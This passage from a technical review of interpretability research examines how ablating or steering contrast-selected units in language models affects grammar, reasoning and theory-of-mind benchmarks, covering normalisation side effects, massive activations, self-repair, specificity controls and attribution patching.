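Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a much narrower contrast, with a separate mask for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Removing the top 1% of units caused an average loss of 7.61 points, but the loss varied widely among the seven models. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.72, together 63% of the total. Four others lost between 3.92 and 5.54. DeepSeek-7B lost only 0.76, less than the average loss of 1.68 from removing random units, so there is no sign that it depends on its grammar units. It may spread grammar over more units than the mask selects, or other units may be able to do the same work.

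Both groups tested Mistral-7B-v0.3. Removing its top 1% of language units, which were chosen by comparing sentences with non-words, lowered BLiMP accuracy by 21.6 points. Removing the units chosen for each grammatical phenomenon, by comparing grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, lowered it by 12.7 points on average. The language units seem to matter more for grammar, probably because they handle ordinary text in general and removing them harms grammar along with everything else. A larger loss therefore doesn't show that a mask is more specialised.

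Kryvosheieva and colleagues report only how ablating the units for one phenomenon affects accuracy on that same phenomenon. They could test specialisation directly by also measuring accuracy on the other 66.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* found a bigger contrast between selected and random units using a different measure, how often the grammatical category of the model's next word changed. It selected 5,228 MLP neurons, 1.1% of the total, that respond to categories such as noun and verb. Disabling them changed the next word's category in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for layer-matched random neurons. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons influence which kind of word comes next. But a sentence can often continue with either a noun or an adjective, so a changed prediction isn't necessarily wrong, and the 41.2% is not comparable with a loss of accuracy.

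### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same method to reasoning and theory of mind in ten instruction-tuned models. They tested the reasoning units on MATH, a set of 4,914 competition-style questions with four options each, and the theory-of-mind units on ToMi, a set of 620 short stories in which someone moves an object. The ToMi questions have two options each. Some are about a character who saw the object move, and others are about a character who was absent and so holds a false belief.

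| Ability | Guessing | Intact | Selected 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (three benchmarks) | varies | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 25 | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| Theory of mind (ToMi) | 50 | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

On average, removing the selected units lowered scores more than removing random units did, by 26 points for language, 1.4 points for mathematics, and 0.15 points for theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore report specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for theory of mind in four.

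The three models tested for reasoning are Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B. Only Phi shows a large effect, losing 8.2 points when the selected units are removed and none when random units are removed. Llama-2-13B-Chat fell from 29.4%, slightly above chance, to 25.5%, which is chance level.

If the selected units support demanding reasoning, removing them should reduce accuracy most on the hardest questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that all three models show this pattern, but Phi's accuracy fell by 14.0 points on the easiest questions and only 4.6 on the hardest. This is partly because Phi was barely above chance on the hardest questions before the removal. As a share of its margin over chance, Phi lost 51% on the easiest questions and 66% on the hardest, which loosely fits the prediction.

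Several other models showed no ability on a task even before ablation, so removing units could not reveal a loss. On MATH, Falcon-7B scored 24.8% and Llama-2-7B-Chat 28.0% before any ablation. On ToMi, those two and Llama-3.2-3B scored within two points of 50%. Llama-3.2-3B answered 93% of the true-belief questions correctly but only 10% of the false-belief ones, so it nearly always named the object's real location, whatever the character believed. Excluding such models leaves eight in which the test could have found specialised units for mathematics and seven for theory of mind.

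Even in capable models, a change in accuracy on ToMi may reflect a shift in which answer the model tends to give. Removing either the selected or the random units reduced Phi's accuracy on false beliefs from 50.7% to 17.8% and raised its accuracy on true beliefs from 86% to at least 97%, because Phi started naming the real location almost every time.

Removing random units also did much more damage here than it did to language. In Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the ToMi score by 17 points, while removing the theory-of-mind units lowered it by fewer than 4. The random result is an average of only three draws, and one of them may have contained a few units that are essential to the model.

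### A larger study finds no effect

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these tests on a larger scale and got a negative result. Two of them had worked on the original study. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models (which take images as well as text), ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same localizers, including 100 arithmetic problems of each kind for reasoning.

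In each model, they set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the resulting loss with the loss from zeroing two control sets, the bottom 1% and a random 1% drawn 15 times. They used three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics, two of which require images. Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger loss than removing the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top or random ones.

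On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units from the arithmetic localizer harmed the models' performance more than ablating the theory-of-mind units had. If the theory-of-mind mask had captured theory of mind, ablating its units should have done more harm than ablating the arithmetic units.

The ranking method may help explain why removing the bottom units does damage. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active units, but their formula ranks units by a signed t-value, so the bottom 1% have large negative t-values. These are the units whose activations are most reliably higher on the control examples. For the arithmetic localizer, these units are more active on 7 + 15 than on 151 + 192, and a model may well need them for mathematics. Units that don't respond to the contrast have t-values near zero and are in the middle of the ranking.

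The problem is worse for hidden-state coordinates. As explained earlier, reversing a coordinate's sign throughout the model leaves the model's output unchanged, but it would move that coordinate from the top of this ranking to the bottom. If Jamaa and colleagues' code follows the formula as printed, the top and bottom groups both contain responsive units and differ only in an arbitrary sign, so there is no reason to expect one group to matter more. The comparison with random units doesn't have this flaw, and the top units failed that test too.

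### Possible explanations for the negative result

The earlier calculation of sampling noise suggests that ten stories per set are probably too few for the theory-of-mind localizer. If most of its mask is noise, removing the masked units should do about as much harm as removing random units, which is what Jamaa and colleagues found. A noisy mask would also help explain why removing the arithmetic units did more harm, since 100 problems per set give a more reliable mask. With 100 problems, a unit needs a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations to reach the 1% threshold on average, compared with 1.1 for 10 stories.

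However, the number of stories can't explain why the arithmetic units failed on mathematics. Jamaa and colleagues blame the narrow contrast, which covers only addition and subtraction, while the benchmarks include geometry, statistics and logic. They propose adding other operations, logic puzzles and memory tasks.

They also point out that they looked only at each layer's output, and that reasoning may depend on activations inside the layer, such as those of attention heads and neurons. This can't be the whole explanation either, because AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the same kind of unit and found large effects on language. It could still be part of the explanation if reasoning is less visible than language in single hidden-state coordinates.

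The statistical test was also too weak to detect a small effect. With 11 models, the average difference between the effects of removing top and random units has to be about two-thirds of its standard deviation across models to be significant. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' results for theory of mind, that standard deviation was 5.2 points, so removing the top units would have to lower the score by about 3.5 points more than removing random ones. With only the five vision-language models, the difference has to exceed 1.2 standard deviations. The study therefore rules out anything like the 26-point effect for language but not an effect of two points.

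The two studies hardly disagree. The first reported success in three or four models out of ten, but its average effect for theory of mind was close to zero. The second also reported no effect on average.

### Specific damage and general damage

The experiment with arithmetic units tests something that a random control can't. A set of units may matter for a task only because it matters for every task. Li and Subramani check for this by subtracting the average loss from removing other tasks' units:

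$$\text{specificity gap} = \text{loss from own units} - \text{average loss from other tasks' units}$$

With heads and MLP blocks selected by one of the two methods, the gap was only 0.7 points across six tasks. Most of those components passed the necessity test, but removing the components selected for a different task would have done about as much harm.

Ideally the comparison runs in both directions, as in Wu and colleagues' test of Chinese and English neurons, described earlier. When they combined the two directions, removing a language's neurons hurt that language more than the other in all 17 models, despite the weak results for English alone. Combining them matters because one language may be easier to disrupt, whichever neurons are removed. Jamaa and colleagues report only one direction. They don't report how removing theory-of-mind units affects mathematics, so their result could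 mean that the arithmetic mask is more damaging in general.

### Theory of mind with more stories

Tsvilodub and colleagues addressed the shortage of stories by having GPT-5 write 100 for each condition, based on stories from brain-imaging studies. They built eight localizers, set the selected units to zero in 20 models, and tested the models on theory of mind and pragmatics. As a control, they used the units with t-values closest to zero. These are the units that respond least, unlike the bottom units in Jamaa and colleagues' study.

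Removing the selected units hurt performance slightly more than removing the control units. The difference on the statistical model's scale was 0.07 for pragmatics and 0.06 for theory of mind. If that is the usual logit scale, 0.06 is about 1.3 percentage points for a model with 70% accuracy. The difference might have been smaller with random units as the control, since some of them would respond to the contrast.

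The small average includes both localizers that worked and localizers that didn't. The table shows how much more removing the selected units hurt performance than removing the control units did. An asterisk marks differences whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Localizer | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in economic games | 0.49* | 0.50* |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.27* | 0.22* |
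| False beliefs and desires, stricter rule | 0.14 (borderline) | 0.15* |
| Moral intent | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Irony and deceit | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Irony and deceit, stricter rule | −0.12 | −0.13* |
| Beliefs, desires, irony and deceit, stricter rule | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| All stories pooled | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The localizer based on economic games had the largest effect, equivalent to about 11 points at 70% accuracy. Its examples are also the most closely matched. In one story, a computer glitch turns a fair offer into an offer of 1 euro, and the other player, Ben, rejects it. The question in the positive example is about what Ben believes, and the question in the negative example is about how much money he will have. Since the story is identical in both, the mask can't reflect its topic or wording, but it could still reflect the form of the answer, because one answer is a statement about a person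 and the other is an amount.

The irony and deceit localizer's failure is harder to explain, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call it puzzling. Recognising irony is part of pragmatics, yet removing the units selected under the stricter rule harmed pragmatics less than removing units that hardly respond. One possible reason is the question at the end of every story, which asks whether the last remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The researchers recorded activations just before the answer, when the model may already be preparing one of those four words. Positive examples always lead to "deceitful" or "ironic" and negative ones to "literal" or "meaningless", so a unit that merely promotes one of these words would enter the mask. The selected units were concentrated in the last layers, where one would expect to find units that choose the answer word.

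The successful localizers may also have selected units with a broader function than theory of mind. In 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested entity tracking, in which the model is given the contents of several boxes and must output the contents of one. For most localizers, removing the selected units reduced performance on this task more than on theory of mind or pragmatics. A story about a moved object requires keeping track of where things are, and units that do this would help with false-belief questions without representing anyone's mind. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent, so the removal didn't harm all kinds of reasoning equally.

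Removing the units caused no credible loss on two benchmarks of general language ability. But with only two language benchmarks, the estimate was too uncertain to show that the loss on pragmatics was credibly larger than the loss on language. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that some of these units matter for theory of mind, but weak evidence that they matter more for it than for other abilities.

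### Why language contrasts work better

The most likely reason is what each contrast leaves out. Non-words lack almost everything that a language benchmark measures, so most units that process ordinary text can show a difference in activation. The reasoning contrast compares hard sums with easy ones, so its mask may miss units that add in both. The units it does select may respond to three-digit numbers, and such units are of little use in a geometry problem.

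Close matching removes misleading differences, such as the topic of a story, but it can also exclude from the selection the units that both examples need. The results for grammar fit this explanation. On BLiMP, removing the top 1% of units selected by the loose contrast between sentences and non-words lowered the score by 22 points more than removing random units. When the units were selected by contrasting minimally different sentences, the difference was 6 points. The two experiments used mostly different models, but the gap also appears in Mistral-7B. The economic-games localizer shows that a closely matched contrast can still work if only one of the two questions requires the ability.

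The language tests also resemble their localizers more closely than the reasoning tests do. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected and tested units on sentences from the same templates. AlKhamissi and colleagues' language benchmarks all consist of ordinary sentences, like the positive examples in their localizer. A mask for reasoning is selected on short sums but tested on competition problems.

An effect on reasoning is also harder to detect, because the models start closer to guessing and lose more accuracy when random units are removed. On ToMi, the average model scored 15 points above guessing and lost 5 of them to random ablation. On BLiMP, it scored 33 points above guessing and lost only 2. Removing real theory-of-mind units could therefore have lowered ToMi accuracy by only about 10 points more than removing random units did.

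Models may have no compact set of units for reasoning, or they may have several such sets that can replace one another. But the failure of a contrast isn't good evidence for either possibility, particularly since *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found separate neurons for physical reasoning by ranking neurons on their estimated effect.

To test how much of the gap comes from the number of examples, AlKhamissi and colleagues could build the language mask from only 10 sentences and 10 strings of non-words, then ablate the units it selects in the same ten models. If accuracy still fell sharply, the small number of stories would not explain the theory-of-mind results well. If it didn't, researchers would need to repeat the theory-of-mind tests with larger sets before drawing conclusions from them.

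## What the mask does to the rest of the network

The intervention directly changes only the units the mask selects. Every later layer then computes its activations from the changed hidden state, so units marked 0 in those layers change too. The intervention affects the output only through these later changes, and some of them have nothing to do with the task.

### Normalisation

Attention and the MLP don't read the hidden state directly. In models such as Llama, each reads a copy that a normalisation step called RMSNorm has rescaled to a standard size. The model normalises the hidden state once more before it scores the vocabulary. In the formula, as in *The Hydra Effect*, coordinate $i$ of a hidden state $z$ with $d$ coordinates becomes

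$$\hat{z}_i = g_i\,\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2}}$$

where $g_i$ is a weight that the model learned in training. The divisor includes every coordinate, so changing one coordinate changes the normalised values of all the others.

How much they change depends on the coordinate's size. Suppose a hidden state has 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100, and all the learned weights are 1. The squares add up to 14,095, of which 10,000 comes from the large coordinate, and the divisor is about 1.86.

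| Large coordinate | Its normalised value | Normalised value of the others | Others compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 100 | 53.9 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.86 times |
| Scaled to 150 | 58.9 | 0.39 | 0.73 times |

Zeroing the large coordinate nearly doubles all the other values the next layer receives, whereas zeroing one of the small coordinates would change the others by less than 0.01%.

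Scaling up the large coordinate mostly turns down the unselected units. Multiplying it by 1.5 also increases the normalisation divisor, so its normalised value rises by only 9%, while the other 4,095 values shrink by 27%.

Real models have coordinates like this, and their main function may be to rescale the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines coordinates that are large on nearly every token. Their learned weights were far below average, in one case 0.006 against a mean of 1. With that weight, the large coordinate in the example would reach the next layer as 0.32, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary coordinate. It would contribute little directly but still set the scale of the other coordinates.

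Qiu and colleagues tested this by training models of about two billion parameters. When they capped activations at 100, training failed, and a cap of 1,000 slightly worsened the final model. These results show only that the models needed large activations for something. They got more specific evidence by giving a model another way to rescale, a small learned gate after each normalisation step. The largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the model's predictions improved slightly. So the large coordinates seem to be at least partly a means of rescaling.

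Masks over heads and neurons have the same side effect, because heads and neurons also write to the hidden state. Suppose one head's output makes up 0.1% of the hidden state's squared length and is at right angles to the rest. SADI's best strength for COPA multiplies a selected head's output by 36. The hidden state would become 1.51 times as long, and normalisation would then shrink everything else in it to 66% of its former size.

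### Values the network never meets

A unit may never take the value zero in ordinary use. Hanna and colleagues argue that if performance falls after zero ablation, the researcher can't tell whether the unit mattered or whether the abnormal value disrupted the network.

The clearest example is in Llama-2-7B, where Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024) found that coordinates 1415 and 2533 take very large values at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,500, while a typical activation is about 0.2. They changed just these four values, at the layer where the values first appear, and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

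| Four massive activations in Llama-2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing four activations of ordinary size had no effect. The four massive ones are necessary, but they carry almost no information about the text, since replacing them with a constant works just as well. Anyone using only zero ablation would have identified them as the most important units for all five benchmarks.

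Normalisation probably accounts for part of the collapse. If the other coordinates at the first token are around 0.5, removing the two massive ones makes the remaining normalised values at that token about 90 times larger. Later tokens also attend unusually strongly to the tokens with massive activations, so the change can spread through the whole text.

These coordinates could easily enter a mask. Across 100 texts, the largest massive activation had a standard deviation of 141. If a researcher read activations at a token with this massive activation, and its values on the two inputs in each pair were independent, noise alone would typically shift the average difference over 150 pairs by about 16. No ordinary coordinate could have a raw difference that large. A t-statistic would select the massive coordinate only if its values differed reliably between the two sets. Studies of BLiMP do read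 activations at a final full stop, and Sun and colleagues list Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at punctuation.

Random controls can also remove massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, these activations occur in two hidden-state coordinates and persist from layer 2 to layer 30. A random 1% of hidden-state coordinates has about a 44% chance of including at least one of those two coordinates after at least one of those layers. An average over three or four random draws may therefore depend on whether any draw included a massive activation, though removing one at a late layer may do less harm than removing all four where they first appear.

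### Choosing a replacement value

Mean ablation solves the problem in Sun and colleagues' experiment only because they averaged each massive activation over the kind of token where it occurs. Suppose coordinate 1415 is near 0 on eight tokens of a ten-token sentence and 2,500 on the other two, so its average over all tokens is about 500. Setting it to 500 everywhere would give the eight tokens a value they never normally have and remove most of the constant the model needs on the other two. Studies that mean-ablate hidden-state coordinates should therefore average separately for the first token and for punctuation.

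Hanna and colleagues consider mean ablation less harmful than zero ablation but say it can still produce abnormal activations. They prefer resample ablation, which uses a value that the unit takes on a real input. This works better for single units than for large masks, because if 1,310 coordinates come from one sentence and the rest from another, every value is normal but the combination may not be. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that an ablation may create a set of activations that no input could produce.

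Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values to find which harms the model's predictions least. They replaced randomly chosen activations in attention heads and recorded how often the model's top next-token prediction was right. Besides zero and the mean, they tried the peak, the value a unit takes most often. The table shows accuracy with half of the activations replaced.

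| Replacement value | Mistral-7B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 55.1 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 44.5 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 42.4 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Values from unrelated text | 17.9 to 27.0 | 26.0 to 29.9 |

Mistral lost 12.0 points with zero ablation and 8.8 with peak ablation. Both remove the same information, so at least a quarter of the loss from zero ablation came from the choice of value. But in RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, zero did the least harm of the three constants when 90% of the numbers were replaced. In an image model, the differences were too small to matter.

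The poor result for values from other text doesn't contradict Hanna and colleagues' advice, which concerns a closely matched input, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet", where most of the swapped values hardly change. Pochinkov and colleagues took their values from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text, which feeds false information into half the numbers in every head. A replacement that does little harm also isn't necessarily a good test, since one that leaves the task information in place will do no harm and reveal nothing.

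### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also compensate for what the researcher removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time and measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer.

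McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of reaction. When they disrupted attention layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which partly cancel attention's output in the intact model, had less to cancel and so subtracted less. Together these reactions account for the 70% compensation mentioned earlier, which is the figure for middle layers. The researchers suggest that more important components may be better protected.

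Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single attention heads, on ordinary text from the data used to train the model. They compared the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token, with the fall in that score after they replaced the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. This compensation occurred to some degree for many heads in later layers, in several families of models. But the amount varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head, and removing a head sometimes raised the score. Researchers therefore can't correct for compensation by multiplying the measured drop by a fixed factor.

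Some of this repair doesn't require any later unit to react. Removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, because heads that favour the correct token tend to point the same way as the rest of it. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which raises every score that remains. If the divisor was $S$ before the ablation and is $S'$ afterwards, and no later unit reacts, the score changes by

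$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

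In a study of one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the normalisation divisor more often than other replacements did. On the tokens where the head contributed most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when the head's output was swapped for its output from another text, 99% of the time with the mean, and every time with zero. The study recommends either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisors at their values from the intact run. Running an ablation with and without frozen divisors would show how much of the result comes from normalisation, and the same check would work for steering.

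The last normalisation step can't by itself change which token ranks first, because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor. This problem therefore affects experiments that count correct one-token answers less than those that measure scores or probabilities. The normalisation steps inside earlier layers can still change the answer.

Compensation is a particular problem for masks based on activation differences, because the researcher computes the scores on the intact model. A backup head that does little until another head fails may show almost no difference between positive and negative examples. The mask would then select the active head but not its backup, and ablating the active head would make it look unnecessary. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only separate important components from unimportant ones, since a few components usually matter far more than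 the rest and would stand out even if the network partly compensated for their loss. The effects in the theory-of-mind studies are small, so compensation could hide them more easily.

The network may similarly counteract steering. When Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output, multiplied by three, to the hidden state that the head reads, some heads contributed less than before. These heads may respond to signs that the hidden state already contains what they would add. If later heads do the same, scaling up a selected head would make them write less, and the net effect would be smaller than the steering strength suggests. Other heads contributed more, so it is hard to predict whether later heads would write less or more.

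Damage can also build up instead of fading. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied MLP neurons whose inputs to the nonlinear function have a distribution very unlike a bell curve. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the distance they use to compare distributions. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they took the top 1% of neurons on this measure and set only their negative inputs to zero.

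Applying the mask to the first four layers alone raised errors by 20% on sentences with words such as "ever", which need a negative context. Applying it to late layers had a much smaller effect. Grammatical errors kept increasing as the mask was extended from the early layers to the later ones. These results support the earlier concern about random control units that lie in earlier layers than the selected ones.

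### Units that several tasks share

Changing a unit affects every task that uses it, even if later layers do not respond to the change. Kong and colleagues explain that networks can represent more features than they have neurons through superposition, which means storing several features in overlapping sets of neurons. Ablating a neuron to remove one feature therefore also damages the other features that use it.

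Masks for different tasks share units to varying degrees. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared Gemma-3-4B's units for subject-verb agreement across 90 languages. The masks for Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their units, while those for Tamil and Breton shared none. Languages with more similar grammar generally shared more units. Removing the units in the Czech mask would therefore probably damage agreement in Serbo-Croatian too, although the study didn't test this.

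SADI provides a test of such sharing, using steering instead of ablation. Wang, Yang and Peng selected heads with English COPA questions and scaled them while the model answered the same kind of question in other languages. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.6% in Italian and from 62.8% to 70.0% in Chinese. Selecting heads with questions in the target language gave only slightly higher accuracy, 70.6% in Italian and 70.1% in Chinese. In Swahili, Tamil and Thai, the model was close to guessing with either mask, so those results provide little evidence of whether heads are shared.

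*Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* compares the masks for ten tasks and reports little overlap between multiple-choice tasks and tasks with free answers, particularly for heads and neurons. Masks over hidden-state coordinates overlapped more. Wang, Yang and Peng take the low overlap as a sign that heads and neurons specialise, and attribute the higher overlap to the selected coordinates being in the final layer, close to the output.

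Differences in how the pairs were built could also explain the low overlap. The negative examples included highly toxic texts for the toxicity task, as well as the wrong answers and blanks described earlier. Masks built from such different contrasts would probably differ even if the model used the same heads for all the tasks. The higher overlap for hidden-state coordinates is not good evidence of a shared function either, because SADI ranks raw differences. These favour large coordinates in late layers whatever the task, so the same few coordinates could fill every mask.

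Two random sets of six heads out of 1,024 would share 0.04 heads on average, so the overlap expected by chance is close to zero. The overlap between two masks for the same task is the maximum to expect between masks for different tasks. If two same-task masks share only 30% of their units, a 25% overlap between tasks is close to that maximum. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured this maximum for grammar, but Wang, Yang and Peng don't report it for their tasks.

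Low overlap also doesn't guarantee that an intervention on one task will leave another unaffected. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models, where a circuit is a small part of a model that can do a task when everything else is ablated. Half of the tasks concerned the form of language, and half concerned reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for different language-form tasks had little in common, yet each performed the other language-form tasks better than the reasoning and knowledge tasks. Running one task on another task's circuit therefore revealed a functional similarity that counting shared units had missed.

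### Measuring specificity

The simplest way to check whether an intervention is specific is to run the changed model on other benchmarks. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports that altering 0.1% of MLP neurons changed a target behaviour while accuracy on MMLU stayed within one point. But multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to free writing, such as the damage SADI's hidden-state mask caused on TruthfulQA, so a study should also measure fluency. Perplexity on ordinary text is the usual measure. It is sensitive, but because it averages over all words, it doesn't show which ability the model has lost.

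Cross-task ablation is more informative. With ten tasks and ten masks, a researcher can ablate each mask's units in turn and test all ten tasks, producing a table of 100 losses. If the masks are specific, each task's largest loss will come from ablating its own mask's units. Li and Subramani's specificity gap, described earlier, summarizes such a table in one number.

A mask can also pass the usual comparison with random units just because it does more damage overall. Suppose that removing the selected 1% of units doubles a model's perplexity and lowers its grammar score by 20 points, while removing a random 1% barely changes perplexity and lowers the score by 2 points. The 18-point difference could arise because the selected units handle grammar, or because any intervention that doubled perplexity might have lowered the score that much.

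Kong and colleagues matched the control for damage instead of number of neurons. They took the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions and set the negative inputs of more and more of them to zero, until perplexity was as high as with the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, this took 40% of the neurons in each layer.

| Neurons changed in Llama-3.1-8B | Rise in perplexity | Grammar | Average rise in errors on eight other benchmarks |
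|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% Wasserstein neurons | large | large loss | about 4 points |
| Random 1% | much smaller | little loss | almost none |
| Bottom 40% | matched to the top 1% | little loss | about 11 points |

At equal perplexity, changing the Wasserstein neurons mainly harms grammar, while changing the control neurons mainly harms science, common sense and reading comprehension. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is strong evidence because neither general damage nor differences in how sensitive the tests are to damage can produce both effects. In Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, grammar also suffered most when the Wasserstein neurons were changed, though results on the other benchmarks varied somewhat between models.

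The control is an imperfect match because it changes 40 times as many neurons, which Kong and colleagues chose for their unusually regular distributions. Raising the share of randomly chosen neurons until perplexity matched would show whether the result depends on that choice. One of the eight benchmarks, TruthfulQA, also showed the opposite pattern, with errors rising by 5 points for the Wasserstein neurons and 2 for the control.

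Wasserstein neurons aren't selected by contrasting positive and negative examples, so these results don't support masks of activation differences themselves. But the same control would be easy to apply to the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected. A researcher could remove random units until perplexity was as high as it is without the language units, and then compare the drop in grammar scores with the drop on other tests. For models that produce only nonsense after ablation, the comparison would need a smaller mask, since a model with no abilities left can't show a dissociation.

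### SADI's claim about other abilities

Wang, Yang and Peng say that changing only the top K units leaves irrelevant activations intact and "preserves the model's non-target behaviors". However, those activations stay intact only until the next normalisation step. The non-target behaviours might still survive, because a model could tolerate many small changes to its unselected units.

The experiments hardly address how a mask affects other tasks, because each mask was tested on the same task it was built for. The results don't show how the heads selected for COPA affect performance on film reviews, or whether a model steered to avoid toxic text can still answer trivia questions. The test in other languages comes closer, but the task is still COPA.

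TruthfulQA is the closest the experiments come to testing an ability that the mask wasn't built for, because the units were selected using multiple-choice answers and the model also had to write its own. The head mask, as described earlier, hardly affected how informative the answers were. With a hidden-state mask, the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 51.7%, and the share of truthful ones fell from 66.8% to 35.1%. So the claim holds here for heads but not for hidden-state coordinates.

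The toxicity results need a fluency check for the same reason. A neuron mask reduced the toxicity score on ToxiGen, a benchmark about minority groups, from 49.7 to 17.1, and a hidden-state mask reduced it to 34.4. An automatic classifier produced these scores, and it may rate broken text as harmless. Without a measure of fluency, readers can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, comes from broken text.

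The losses that Luo and colleagues measured on unrelated benchmarks count against the claim that SADI preserves the model's other behaviour, though they may reflect scaling in general more than SADI's mask. Wang, Yang and Peng already had a mask, a benchmark and a tuned strength for each task, which is what a direct test requires. Running every mask on every benchmark and measuring perplexity on ordinary text, with random masks at the same strength as a control, would show how much of that behaviour SADI preserves.

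## Scores based on effect, and masks that are learned

A raw activation difference does not measure how sensitive the output is to the unit. Patching each unit in turn would measure its effect directly, but for the MLP neurons of Llama-2-7B alone this would take more than 350,000 forward passes for each pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from three passes.

### Attribution patching step by step

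The method needs pairs of inputs with different right answers. For example, the next word should be "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". The method also needs a number $L$ that measures how well the model is doing, usually the score of the right next word minus the score of the wrong one. The researcher takes four steps for each pair.

1. Run the model on the original input and record every unit's activation.
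2. Run it on the alternative input and record the activations again.
3. Run a backward pass from $L$, as in training. This gives the gradient for every unit, which is how fast $L$ changes as that unit's activation changes.
4. Multiply each unit's activation difference by its gradient.

The unit's score is the average of this product over all pairs:

$$\text{score}_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_{u,i}^{\text{orig}} - a_{u,i}^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a_{u,i}}$$

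The product approximates how much $L$ would change if the researcher swapped one activation for the other and kept the rest of the input the same. A positive score means the original activation supports the right answer. The table shows three invented units.

| Unit | Activation difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| F | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A mask based on the raw difference would select E first, although F's estimated effect is ten times E's. Attribution patching still misses unit G. The output is very sensitive to G, but G's activation is the same on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing.

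Multiplying by the gradient removes some of the problems with raw differences. If a unit's activations were 1,000 times larger and the later weights 1,000 times smaller, its difference would be 1,000 times larger and its gradient 1,000 times smaller, so their product would be the same. Reversing a hidden-state coordinate's sign throughout the model reverses the sign of both the difference and the gradient, which also leaves the score unchanged. For an attention head, adding up the 128 products gives one score, which stays the same if the head's numbers are rotated.

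The original sentence also doesn't have to come from the same class in every pair. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 after plural subjects and 1 after singular ones. If half the original sentences are plural and half singular, the differences are +2 and −2, and their average is zero. But the right answer changes too, so the gradient might be +0.5 for the plural sentences and −0.5 for the singular ones. Multiplying each difference by its gradient gives 1 in both cases, so the unit's score is 1. This makes attribution patching suitable for tasks such as addition, where neither "86 + 15" nor "86 + 16" is the positive example.

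### When the estimate is wrong

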